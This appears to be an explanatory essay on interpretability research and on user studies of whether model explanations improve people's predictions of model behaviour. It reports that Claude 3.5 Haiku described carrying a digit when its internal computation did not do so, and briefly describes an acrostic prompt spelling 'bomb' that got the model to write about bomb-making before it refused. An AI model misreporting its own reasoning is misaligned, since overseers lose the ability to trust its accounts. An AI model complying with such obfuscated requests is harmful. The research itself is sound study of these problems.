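The researcher first writes down the human method as a testable hypothesis. For two-digit addition, the method might be to add the ones, carry if they reach ten, and then add the tens. Next she looks inside the model for something that could correspond to each step. The model passes its input through a series of layers, and its internal state at each layer is a list of numbers called activations. She can train a probe, a small statistical model that predicts some fact from the activations, such as whether the sum needs a carry. Then she alters the activations that seem to represent the carry, so as to remove it, and checks whether the answer drops by ten, as the hypothesis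 predicts. Finally, she compares the mechanism that passes this test with the human method and with the model's own description of what it did.

### Where an image classifier looks

With image classifiers, researchers often make a simpler comparison and ask whether the model relied on the same part of the picture as a person would. A saliency method scores each part of an input by how much it mattered to the output. People usually view the scores as a heatmap, one picture at a time, which makes it easy to pick only the most convincing examples. *Shared Interest* (Boggust, Hoover and colleagues, 2021) replaced this inspection with three numbers computed from G, the set of pixels a person marked as relevant, and S, the set the saliency method picked out.

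- IoU = |G ∩ S| / |G ∪ S|, the overlap as a share of everything in either set
- Ground truth coverage (GTC) = |G ∩ S| / |G|, the share of the person's region that the model relied on
- Saliency coverage (SC) = |G ∩ S| / |S|, the share of the model's region that the person had marked

Suppose a dermatologist outlines a mole that covers 40 small squares of a photograph. The saliency method picks 20 squares, 16 of them inside the outline. SC is 16/20 = 0.80, so the classifier relied mostly on the mole. GTC is 16/40 = 0.40, so it relied on less than half of the mole. The two sets together cover 44 squares, so IoU is 16/44 = 0.36.

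Combining these scores with whether the prediction was right gives eight patterns:

| Overlap | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Regions nearly match (high IoU) | Human aligned | Confuser |
| Model relied on part of the person's region (high SC, low GTC) | Sufficient subset | Insufficient subset |
| Model relied on the person's region and its surroundings (high GTC, low SC) | Context dependent | Context confusion |
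| Regions barely overlap (low IoU) | Sufficient context | Distractor |

The mole in the example is a sufficient subset if the diagnosis was right. A classifier that recognises a snowmobile by the rider's helmet relies on sufficient context and will probably fail on a parked snowmobile.

Boggust and colleagues spent half an hour reviewing a melanoma classifier's cases with a dermatologist. When the classifier had relied on skin around the mole as well as the mole itself, she was interested rather than alarmed, because cancerous cells can lie beyond the visible border. She said "I would discard the model" after seeing how often it had called a mole benign because of artefacts elsewhere in the picture, which occurred only in the benign training images. This is one expert's reaction, but it shows why a mismatch between the region a model uses and the region a human marked needs interpreting.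 The surrounding skin may have held real evidence, while the artefacts would mislead the classifier in a clinic.

Boggust and colleagues overstate what their scores measure when they describe them as a comparison of model reasoning with human reasoning. If two judges looked at the same mole, one attending to its colour and the other to its ragged edge, IoU would be 1. The scores also depend on the saliency method, and the researchers set aside the dispute over how reliable such methods are. For the melanoma images, they always took the five patches with the highest scores. If a mole fits inside one patch, the other four must lie outside it, so SC will be low even if the classifier relies on the mole. A tester can check a suspicious case by covering the artefact and running the classifier again, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did when they removed the photographer's tag from the horse pictures.

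### How a language model adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by their employer, Anthropic. A single neuron in such a model usually responds to many unrelated things, so they trained a substitute network with 30 million units, called features, which are easier to interpret. For each prompt, they used the substitute to graph which features raised or lowered which others. The graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, so they tested it by changing those features in the original.

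In one case, the evidence supported the hypothesis that the model uses the same steps as a person. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a person would think of Texas and then of its capital. The graph contained features for Texas between those for Dallas and those for Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and switched on California's, the model answered "Sacramento". In addition to this two-step path, the graph had a direct link from Dallas to Austin.

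For 36 + 59, by contrast, the graph split into two paths. One path estimated the sum, with features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" leading to "the sum is near 92". The other used only the last digits, where a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 led to "the sum ends in 5". The model answered 95, which is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The last-digit path resembles the addition table that children memorise, but nothing in the graph resembled carrying a 1 into the tens column.

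The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It wrote that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The researchers computed the graph again for this longer conversation and found the same two paths. Lindsey and colleagues explain that a model learns to give explanations by imitating those in its training text, but learns its method of adding separately. The training text includes many descriptions of carrying by people, so the model's answer is a good description of how people add.

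To test the last-digit path, the researchers used text that doesn't look like addition, a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* in which the model had to predict the year. The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active there. When they replaced it with the feature for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, which ends in 8, as the sum of 9 and 9 does. This is good evidence that the path computes the last digit of a sum. The swap doesn't test the rough-size path, and the claim that the model never carries a digit still depends on an incomplete graph.

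The two-path account makes a prediction that a user could check without seeing inside the model. If the rough estimate is too far off, the answer should be wrong by exactly ten and end in the right digit. A pupil who forgets to carry would also give 85 instead of 95, so that error wouldn't distinguish the two methods, but an answer of 105 would, because forgetting to carry never makes a sum too large.

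Other models add differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, and propose that the models add by manipulating it. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, found models that looked only one digit ahead for a carry. Such a model, writing its answer to 147 + 255 from left to right, would begin with 3, because the tens digits add up to 9 and suggest no carry. But the ones digits add up to 12, which carries 1 into the tens and then 1 into the hundreds, so the answer is 402. In 147 + 265, the tens digits add up to 10, so looking one digit ahead is enough to detect the carry. A person adding from the right finds both sums equally easy, so she would have no reason to trust the model less on the first.

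Readers can draw the wrong inference from a model's output even when the model offers no explanation. In another case, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a phrase whose initials spelled "bomb" and asked how to make one. The model wrote the word, then a sentence about making a bomb, and only then refused. In the graph, each initial contributed its own piece of the output, and no feature combined them into a word with a meaning, though a reader would assume that the model had recognised the word before writing it.

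### Boards, maps and orbits

These studies looked for the steps of a calculation. Earlier work examined whether a model trained only to predict sequences learns the structure of whatever produced them.

Li and colleagues found a representation of the board in an Othello model. Neel Nanda and colleagues later showed that a probe's success can depend on how the researcher describes the board. The researcher can label each piece as black or white, as a spectator would, or by whether it belongs to the player about to move, and the two descriptions give different results. A researcher who tried only the black and white labels could conclude that the model had learned less about the board than it had.

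*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar result for geography, in which Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark projected a language model's internal vectors onto a suitable plane and a map of the world appeared. Gurnee and Tegmark also found a comparable ordering of historical figures and events in time. Because a probe can also extract coordinates from an untrained network, researchers should compare any map it extracts from a trained model with what the same probe extracts before training.

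A stricter test is whether a model can use its knowledge to learn something new. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on simulated orbits until it could accurately predict a planet's next position, even in solar systems it had not seen. Such predictions don't require Newton's law of gravity, since Kepler could make them in the seventeenth century by fitting ellipses. Newton's law also gives the force on the planet, so the researchers trained the network a little further on examples of the force. If it had learned Newton's law in order to predict orbits, a few examples should have been enough. But its force predictions were poor, and the formula that best fitted them made no physical sense and changed with the sample of solar systems.

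For cases with a countable set of states, such as Othello boards, Vafa and colleagues turn this idea into two scores. They give each board an arbitrary label of 0 or 1, train the model on a few labelled games, and look at how it labels the rest. Write φ(x) for the board that a sequence of moves x leads to, and m(x) for the model's label:

- R-IB = P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′)), how often it treats the same board alike
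- D-IB = P(m(x) ≠ m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)), how often it tells different boards apart

A model that labels everything 1 gets a perfect R-IB and a D-IB of zero, so both scores are necessary. The tested models tended to group boards by which moves were legal next. This is enough to predict the next legal move, but two boards can allow the same moves and still have different pieces on them. This result is compatible with the earlier finding, because a model may have a representation of the board that affects its next move and still not rely on it when learning a new task.

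Liu and colleagues traced much of the failure with orbits to how the coordinates were encoded. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, with no indication of which symbols stood for neighbouring places. It had to learn the spatial layout from scratch and learned it badly, and without distances it couldn't compute a force that depends on them. Liu's team gave their own network continuous coordinates and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up. The network fitted ellipses, as Kepler had, when given a long record of past positions, but developed representations of Newton's forces when given only the most recent ones.

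Accurate prediction doesn't guarantee that a network has found the underlying law, though nothing about this type of network prevents it from doing so. People also differ in this respect. Kepler described the planets' orbits accurately without knowing the law of gravitation, which Newton found later. A researcher who asks whether a network "reasons about orbits like a person" therefore needs to specify which kind of human reasoning they mean. All these networks were small and were trained only on orbits or games, so the results don't show what a chatbot has learned about physics from textbooks.

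### Words a model is ready to say

Recent work has gone back to large language models with a cheaper way of reading them. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for internal representations that a model could put into words if the occasion arose. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the activations at one layer shifts the model's final state, there or later in the text:

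J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the final state at the same or a later position t′. Averaging over positions and a thousand prompts captures what an activation generally disposes the model to say, rather than effects specific to one text. To get a ranked list of words, the researchers multiply an activation by J_ℓ, then apply the model's own last step, which turns a final state into a score for every token.

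Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it ranked high on the lens partway through the layers. When the researchers swapped the component for "spider" with one for "ant" and left the rest of the activation unchanged, the answer became 6. Across 50 such prompts, the swap produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

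Swapping the animals took effect earlier than swapping the numbers, by about 17% of the model's layers, which suggests that the model identifies the animal before it works out the number of legs. If "spider" had worked only because its component already contained a trace of "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth. In a longer sum, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successive layers of Opus 4.5, the same order in which a person would calculate them. A model can therefore go through the same intermediate results as a person and still do each addition in its own way, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does.

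The researchers also deleted the ten strongest lens components at each position. With the heaviest deletion, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but the model still classified the sentiment of a text about as well as before. Gurnee and colleagues compare this to the difference between deliberate thought and habit in people, though they note that the tasks a model does automatically only partly match those people do automatically. A company studying its own products ran most of these experiments. *J-Space*, an article by an outside author, reproduces a small example on an open model.

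### Information that is there but does no work

The same paper shows most clearly that a fact can be readable in a model without affecting what the model does. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 passages in languages such as Spanish and gave it four kinds of task: naming the language, answering a question that depended on it (such as naming a famous author who wrote in it), continuing the passage, or saying whether the passage switched languages partway through. "Spanish" was about equally readable in the model during all four. The researchers then replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside the model.

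| Task | After the swap |
|---|---|
| Name the language | "French" |
| Name an author who wrote in it | Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez |
| Continue the passage | Still fluent Spanish |
| Spot a French sentence in the passage | Still spotted |

A probe would have found "Spanish" every time, and a researcher who relied on the probe alone would have concluded that the model used that representation every time. To continue in Spanish, the model must have drawn on information about the language stored in another form. The experiment used only eight passages, but nearly all of them showed the same pattern.

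A model can also use information that the lens doesn't show. When the model continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke its lines in about the right place, yet the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked how many characters a line had, numbers appeared, and swapping them changed the answer from 46 to 65. A researcher who looked for the count only while the model was continuing the text would have under-attributed, because the model was using the information.

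Only an intervention can distinguish these cases, and it should include a control. For a set of two-step questions, the researchers built a representation of the unspoken concept without using the lens, then split it into the small part the lens could read and the much larger remainder. Swapping the readable part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials, compared with 28% when they swapped the remainder. When they held the readable part fixed so that the remainder couldn't act through it, the remainder's rate fell to 6%. This control showed that the effect came mainly from the smaller, readable part.

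### Labels as projection

A researcher labels a feature by looking at texts on which it is active and deciding what they have in common. She uses human categories to do this. Freire and colleagues warn that even experts beg the question when they describe systems in words that already imply understanding. If she labels a feature "regret", she has attributed a mental state to the model before running any test.

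In one experiment in the 2026 paper, the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copied an unrelated sentence. The forbidden concept appeared on the lens anyway, and in 82% of trials so did the word "damn". The figure was 30% in a version of the model without the later training that makes it an assistant. When the instruction was to think about the bridge, "damn" never appeared. Gurnee and colleagues haven't shown that the failure causes the word, so they call their own reading speculative, even though "damn" is easy to read as annoyance at having failed. The instruction alone might cause it, since people often say "damn" in stories about trying not to think of something.

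A better experiment would word the instruction so that the model sometimes follows it. If "damn" is just as common when the bridge doesn't appear, it is a response to the instruction, and the label "annoyance at failing" is wrong.

Several habits guard against such labels. Lindsey and colleagues chose theirs before measuring the effects of any intervention, so they could not adjust a label to fit the result. A second person can label the same features without knowing what result the researchers expect. It also helps to look for cases where a feature is inactive when its label predicts activity, or the reverse. For example, the label "6 plus 9" seemed wrong when its feature became active in a table of astronomical observations. But the model was predicting the end of an interval that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes, which fit the label.

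The Jacobian lens names only concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words. Swapping countries worked much better than swapping number words like "three". The model may still have the concept of three but calculate with small numbers somewhere the lens doesn't reach, or represent three in a way that doesn't line up with the word.

### What nobody has explained yet

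Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. Even in those cases, the graphs capture a small part of what the model does, and they don't explain how it selects which earlier words to draw on at each point. The lens components in the 2026 study account for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activations, and the first third of the layers is mostly unreadable. The swaps showed that small components can matter a great deal, but someone who claims that a model does *not* do something needs to know what the rest of the activations contain.

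Researchers can measure part of this gap. The substitute network includes terms for whatever it fails to reproduce, and if those terms contribute heavily to an answer, the graph may omit the decisive step. Researchers can also keep only the parts in the explanation, disable the others, and see whether the model behaves the same way. For a user, the most useful check is whether the explanation predicts new successes and failures, as the account of one-digit lookahead does for 147 + 255.

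### What internal evidence can show about understanding

Asking a model questions is a quicker and more reliable way to find out whether it answers correctly than examining its internals. Internal evidence helps by suggesting which questions to ask. For example, testers would have little reason to try a melanoma classifier on malignant moles with artefacts in the picture until someone noticed that it relied on those artefacts.

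The evidence is more useful for judging whether an ability transfers. The feature for 6 plus 9 worked in bare sums, citations and astronomical tables, which is a reason to expect the model to add correctly in other unfamiliar settings. When a network fits a different law of gravity to each sample, there is reason to expect it to fail in unfamiliar settings. In both cases, the tester still has to try the model in the new settings.

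This research most directly addresses the claim that a model works by human-like steps, which can be true of one step and false of the next. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku went from Dallas to Texas to Austin, as a person might. To add 36 and 59, it used a memorised table, as people do, but apparently didn't carry. A user who believes that it "adds like me" is partly right, but it is most important for her to know that the model's description of its method is not evidence either way. Whether showing her how the model adds would improve her predictions is a separate empirical question.

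If a model has an internal map of the world, its representations of Paris and Berlin are related to each other roughly as the cities are. Anyone who thinks meaning consists of such relations will count this as evidence that the model means something by "Paris". Bender and Koller would not, because the model learned the map from text and nothing in the map connects the word to the city.

The 2026 study comes closest to a finding about conscious experience but doesn't establish one. Its title refers to global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious in people when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. The lens components share several properties with such a workspace. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model feels anything, and according to *J-Space*, the result shows neither that it does nor that it doesn't. One of the study's experiments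 weakens a common argument for machine experience. When the researchers deleted lens components, the model's language became flat and mechanical, both when it described its own stream of consciousness and when it described how a person feels while waiting by the phone for bad news. The components support writing about anyone's experience, so the flat self-description is weak evidence that deleting them removed an experience of the model's own.

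## Testing whether explanations correct people's picture of a model

Suppose a user believes that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds the way she does, and someone then tells her that one path in the model estimates the size of the sum while another works out its last digit. To check whether this explanation corrected her belief, a tester can give her new sums and ask her to predict the model's answers, including which ones it will get wrong. If she predicts better than she did before the explanation, it helped. This test measures simulatability, which is how well a person who has seen explanations can predict the model's outputs on new inputs.

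Asking her whether she now understands the model is quicker, but her answer may only show that she found the explanation satisfying. Claude's own claim that it carried the 1 would probably satisfy her more than the account of the two paths, because it describes what she does herself, but it would leave her mistake uncorrected.

### Predicting the model, mistakes included

A person can predict a good model's outputs fairly well while knowing nothing about the model. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used a classifier that labelled film reviews as positive or negative and was right 81% of the time. Anyone who judges the reviews correctly and assumes the classifier will agree therefore predicts 81% of its outputs. To reduce this strategy's score to 50%, Hase and Bansal chose test reviews so that the classifier was wrong on half of them.

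The 32 participants were undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. In one test, they studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its outputs on new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations added and predicted the outputs on the new inputs again. In the other, they saw an input and the model's output, and predicted what the model would do if some of the input's words or figures were changed, first without an explanation and then with one. Half of the tests used film reviews, and the other half used personal records from which a second model predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

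Before seeing explanations, participants predicted 63% of the outputs for reviews and 71% for records. Two of the five explanation methods gave a clear improvement in at least one test. LIME, which lists the features that seem to matter most near a given input, raised accuracy on records by 11 points. A method that showed the most similar known example raised accuracy on changed inputs by about 10 points. Both estimates have a margin of about 9 points either way. These results are tentative because Hase and Bansal made 20 comparisons by grouping the same responses in two ways, and about one in 20 would pass the usual threshold for statistical significance by luck. The margins are also wide enough that the other methods may help by a few points.

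Participants also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed "why the system thought what it did". The researchers found no evidence that these ratings predicted who would get the model's next output right. For reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. A combination of four methods received some of the highest ratings but did not clearly improve participants' predictions.

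### Three things a person could learn

"Understanding the model" can also mean several things. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) separates three targets that experiments measure. This table uses the example of a model that tries to detect fake hotel reviews.

| Target | Question about one review *x* | Notation |
|---|---|---|
| The true rule of the task | Is the review fake? | f(x) |
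| The model's rule | Will the model call it fake? | g(x) |
| The model's errors | Is the model wrong about it? | z(x) = 1 if f(x) ≠ g(x), otherwise 0 |

Most methods compute an explanation from the model *g* alone. Such an explanation can help a person predict the model's answer if she hasn't seen it. Once she has seen it, she needs to know whether it is right, which depends on *f*. An explanation computed from *g* contains no information about *f* beyond what is already in the model's answer. Chen, Feng and colleagues conclude that explanations alone can improve people's understanding of the model's rule, but not of the task or the model's errors. To understand those better, people also need relevant intuitions of their own.

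They illustrate this with an alien who knows no human language and watches a model sort articles by topic. The explanations highlight "basketball" in articles that the model labels as sport. The alien can learn that this string of symbols goes with that label and use it to predict the model's next label. But it cannot tell whether an article really is about sport, so it can do no better than accept every label.

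A hotel manager knows more than the alien, but what she knows may mislead her. Suppose the model flags a review of her Chicago hotel as fake and the explanation highlights the word "Chicago". She learns that the model associates the city's name with fakes, which will help her predict its next flags. If she doesn't know how fake reviews differ from real ones, the highlight won't help her judge whether this flag is right. If she thinks that naming the city is irrelevant, she will probably reject the flag. But "Chicago" was a useful clue in the data behind this example, because crowdworkers had invented the fake reviews, and people writing fiction are less likely to mention details such as the street. Her intuition would lead her to overrule the model when it had good evidence.

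She would be better off knowing how often the model is right when "Chicago" weighs heavily in its decision. Calculating that figure requires checking the model's flags against the truth, so it contains information about errors that an explanation computed from the model alone lacks.

The researchers also ran an experiment in which 242 people guessed from age and education whether someone earned more than $50,000. They saw an invented model's prediction, with the feature it had supposedly used highlighted. People who saw the features labelled only "A" and "B" agreed with the model 71% of the time, compared with 54% for people who saw the real names. Part of this gap comes from the design, because half of the predictions went against common sense and only people who saw the real names could notice this.

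A better comparison kept the predictions the same and changed which feature was highlighted. It used the 70 people who believed that education and age both go with higher income and that education matters more. They agreed with 91% of the predictions when education was highlighted and 84% when age was. The highlight affected how often people agreed, but the experiment did not measure accuracy. Chen, Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not directly test their theorems.

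### Showing the whole model

When a model is small enough, a designer can show people the model itself instead of an explanation. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with a total of 3,800 people. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York flats, most of them with help from a model that multiplied each feature by a weight and added up the results. Each bathroom, for example, added $350,000. Some participants saw the weights and others saw only the predictions. The model used either two features or eight, but every version made the same predictions for ordinary flats. For each flat, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price.

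People who saw a model with two weights predicted its output best. People who saw all eight weights did worse than those who saw none, probably because there was too much to take in. On ordinary flats, people who saw the two weights followed the model no more closely than people who used the eight-feature model with its weights hidden, although the model was more accurate than they were.

The last flat had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high because it counted each bathroom at full value. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't, even though the weight that caused it was on their screens. The researchers had invented this flat, so it had no true price. For a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who saw the weights did not stay significantly closer to the model's prediction, but their estimates were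 less accurate. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, had similar results.

The people who saw two weights therefore knew the model's rule better but were worse at catching its errors. The argument about the three targets doesn't predict this harm. It limits what a perfectly rational reader could learn, but looking at the weights would not make such a reader overlook the bathrooms.

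### Explanations that raise agreement

Many earlier studies had reported that explanations improve people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI was much better at the task than the people in almost all of these studies. In one study of fake reviews, people alone got 51% right, the AI got 87%, and people with the AI's help got 75%. When the AI is that much better, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their score, even if they can't tell when it is wrong.

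Bansal and colleagues matched the AI's accuracy to people's. The AI judged 84% of beer reviews correctly, and unaided participants judged 82% correctly. Participants who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence reached 89%. Those who also saw the words behind the recommendation highlighted reached 88%, which is not a significant difference. Explanations also did not significantly improve accuracy on book reviews or on logic questions from a law school admission test. Highlights chosen by a person did no better than those chosen by an algorithm.

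On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's recommendations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The overall score hid these opposite effects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an explanation makes people accept 1% more of the 42 correct recommendations in a set of 50, and 5% more of the 8 wrong ones. They gain 0.42 correct answers and lose 0.40, so their average barely changes even though they accept more of the AI's mistakes. Anyone running such a test should score the cases where the model is wrong separately.

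The book reviews were an exception. When the AI misjudged one, people who saw its explanation did about 5 points better than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of these mistakes were obvious to humans, so participants learned to rely on the AI less. This fits the argument that explanations can help people spot errors only if they already have relevant knowledge.

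The confidence scores were hard to beat, possibly because the researchers had calibrated them with labelled examples, so they already contained information about errors. Highlighted words are not calibrated against correct answers in this way.

Technical training doesn't remove the problem. In 2020 Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues found that the data scientists they studied trusted popular interpretability tools too much and often misused them. Few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed.

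### Two studies with language models

The studies described so far used classifiers and simple formulas, but language models generate explanations of their own output in fluent prose. Two recent studies with people found the same pattern, although each tested only one or two models, which are now old.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had 28 volunteers predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Participants saw a question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question with something changed, and predicted the answer to the follow-up. Later they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer. With explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. The accuracy gain amounts to 14 more correct answers in 700 predictions, which could easily be chance. The abstract's claim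 that explanations "consistently improve" accuracy is stronger than the human results support. On follow-ups that reversed an assumption in the original question, people were right 36% of the time without explanations and 40% with them, both below the 50% expected from random guessing.

People also rely on explained answers more, whether or not the answers are right. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult two-option questions along with answers from a fictitious model called Theta. ChatGPT had written the explanations, after the researchers told it which answer to defend. These figures are for answers without links to sources:

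| | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with a bare answer | 67% | 78% |
| Agreed with an explained answer | 78% | 83% |
| Rating of the explained answer's justification (1 to 7) | 5.52 | 5.51 |

The ratings were nearly identical, so participants could not tell a sound case from an unsound one. Participants often agreed with wrong answers even without explanations, because the researchers had picked questions most people get wrong. The study measured whether people accepted the answers, not whether they could predict the model's behavior.

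Many researchers now save money by replacing the human readers with a language model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), for instance, trains one model to predict another's behavior from its explanations, and uses the score to estimate how useful the explanations are to people. Hong and Roth's results are a reason for caution, because explanations improved a weaker language model's predictions by about 30 points and a stronger one's by about 15, but people's by 2. On the questions that people had answered, the yes-or-no answers of the model standing in for them matched theirs only about 60% of the time.

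*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) found that machine stand-ins for people often solve the task themselves and barely use the explanation. In several tests, the classifier was right on only half the items, so always giving the correct label would have predicted 50% of its outputs. The stand-in predicted over 70% without seeing any explanation or example, so it must have shared at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Hiding the category names was supposed to stop the stand-in from solving the task itself, but an "explanation" that merely gave away the hidden name then scored higher than every real method. These tests used machine readers, but people can also answer the question themselves and assume that the model will agree.

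### Reading human reasons into an explanation

An explanation can itself lead people to attribute human-like reasoning to a model. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, one participant complained that one-sentence answers "did not explain how Theta arrived at its conclusion". The longer answers didn't explain this either, because they were arguments for a conclusion the researchers had chosen in advance. We usually take a colleague's argument as her reason for believing the conclusion, and this participant seems to have read Theta's answers the same way.

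Alon Jacovi and colleagues argue that an explanation's success depends on what people take from it as well as on what it contains. People interpret a model's behaviour with the everyday concepts they use for one another, such as reasons and intentions, so they are likely to misunderstand an explanation that omits something these concepts lead them to expect. Suppose a method highlights "funny" in a positive film review. If a friend highlighted the word, we would assume she thought the film was funny, and we would expect "not funny" to change her mind. But the method's highlight may mean only that deleting the word lowers the model's score, and the model might score "not funny" just as highly.

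People can misread even explanations that directly show each word's importance to a model by the strength of its highlighting. Hendrik Schuff and colleagues found that readers' judgments of a word's importance depended partly on irrelevant features such as its length.

An explanation of an image classifier's output may have little to do with what the classifier learned. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the learned values in image classifiers with random ones and computed the saliency maps again. Some methods' maps changed, as they should have. Others stayed much the same and still traced the outlines of objects, as a simple edge detector would. Someone who sees the outline of a bird in such a map will naturally conclude that the classifier recognised the bird by its shape, because that is how she recognised it. The map could also score well on Boggust and colleagues' measures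 of overlap with the region a person marked. A tester should therefore run any saliency method on a randomised copy of the model first, and discard the method if the maps look the same as the original model's.

### The feeling of understanding

People overestimate their understanding of many things besides AI. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. People lowered their ratings after trying to write out step by step how the devices work, an effect Rozenblit and Keil called the illusion of explanatory depth. In 2021, Michael Chromik and colleagues reported a similar drop among people who had read explanations of a model's predictions and then had to answer questions about the model. A user's rating of her own understanding is therefore more informative if she gives it after trying to predict the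 model's output.

Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues found in 2022 that people had a stronger illusion of understanding how other humans make decisions than of understanding how algorithms do, even though algorithms are less familiar. They attribute this to people projecting their own understanding of decision-making more onto other humans than onto algorithms.

This finding counts against the idea that people simply treat machines as they treat each other. But people can project less onto algorithms than onto other people and still project a good deal. In He and colleagues' study, people projected themselves onto an AI nearly as strongly as onto other people. The two studies measured different things, and people may project more onto a chatbot that gives its reasons in the first person than onto an algorithm that returns a score. Repeating Bonezzi and colleagues' comparison with a chatbot would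 test this.

### What distinguished the explanations that helped

Explanations improved predictions when they gave people a criterion that the model also applied to the new case. Hase and Bansal used a review that read "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", which the model classified as positive. LIME listed "funny" and "moment" as the main positive words and gave "sucks" a small negative weight. The changed version replaced "sucks" with "bothers" and kept the positive words, so a reader could work out that the label would still be positive. Correct predictions rose from three out of six to five out of six among people who saw explanations from LIME or the similar-example method.

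In an unsuccessful case, the model also gave a positive label to "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events". One method's explanation was that reviews like this containing "bittersweet" were very likely to get the same label. The changed version had "teary" instead, and an explanation that gives only a sufficient condition for a label doesn't help people predict the label when that condition is missing. After people had seen explanations from the various methods, only 7 of their 13 predictions were correct.

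Hong and Roth saw the same difference in the reasons their participants gave. One participant predicted GPT-4's answer about free school lunches by applying a fact about who is eligible from its explanation. Another read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. The comparison was persuasive, but it didn't determine GPT-4's answer. Before relying on an explanation, a user can use it to predict the model's answer to a slightly different question, and then ask the model that question.

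To catch errors, people needed something to check the answer against. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding source links to an answer without an explanation reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78% to 68% and raised agreement with right ones from 67% to 73%, though participants clicked the links only about a quarter of the time. Adding an explanation as well raised agreement with wrong answers back to 77%.

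Participants also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted it. Theta claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Only three questions had contradictions like this, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways. Still, they show that an explanation can give readers a way to catch an error, which a simple classifier doesn't offer. The argument about the three targets assumes that a model's answer already makes the best use of what the model contains. Here the figures in the explanation supported a better answer, and a reader could divide one by the other to get about half without knowing anything about South America.

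The timing of people's own judgment may matter as well. In the third of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments, participants estimated every price before they saw the model. Those who were then shown its weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, the researchers showed some participants a note that pointed out a flat's unusual layout but didn't explain how the model worked. With the note, people corrected the model about as well whether or not they saw its weights.

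## Reading a model's written reasoning as an account of how it thinks

A reasoning model writes a trace before it answers, and many products show users that text, or a summary of it, as the model's "thinking". People are more likely to take this text for human thought than any other kind of explanation a model gives. It is written in the first person, goes one step at a time, and includes the interjections people use when they work something out. DeepSeek-R1 can produce pages of text full of "hmm", "wait a minute" and "aha" for a small problem. Until recently, people had only seen this kind of text written by other people. Freire and colleagues recall that Descartes considered the appropriate use of words in endlessly varied situations to be the only reliable outward sign of thought.

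Developers create some of the resemblance. DeepSeek's first version, R1-Zero, mixed English and Chinese in its traces. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* that the company added data and filtering steps to the released version to reduce this mixing. They also note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't show users the actual trace, only what seems to be a summary.

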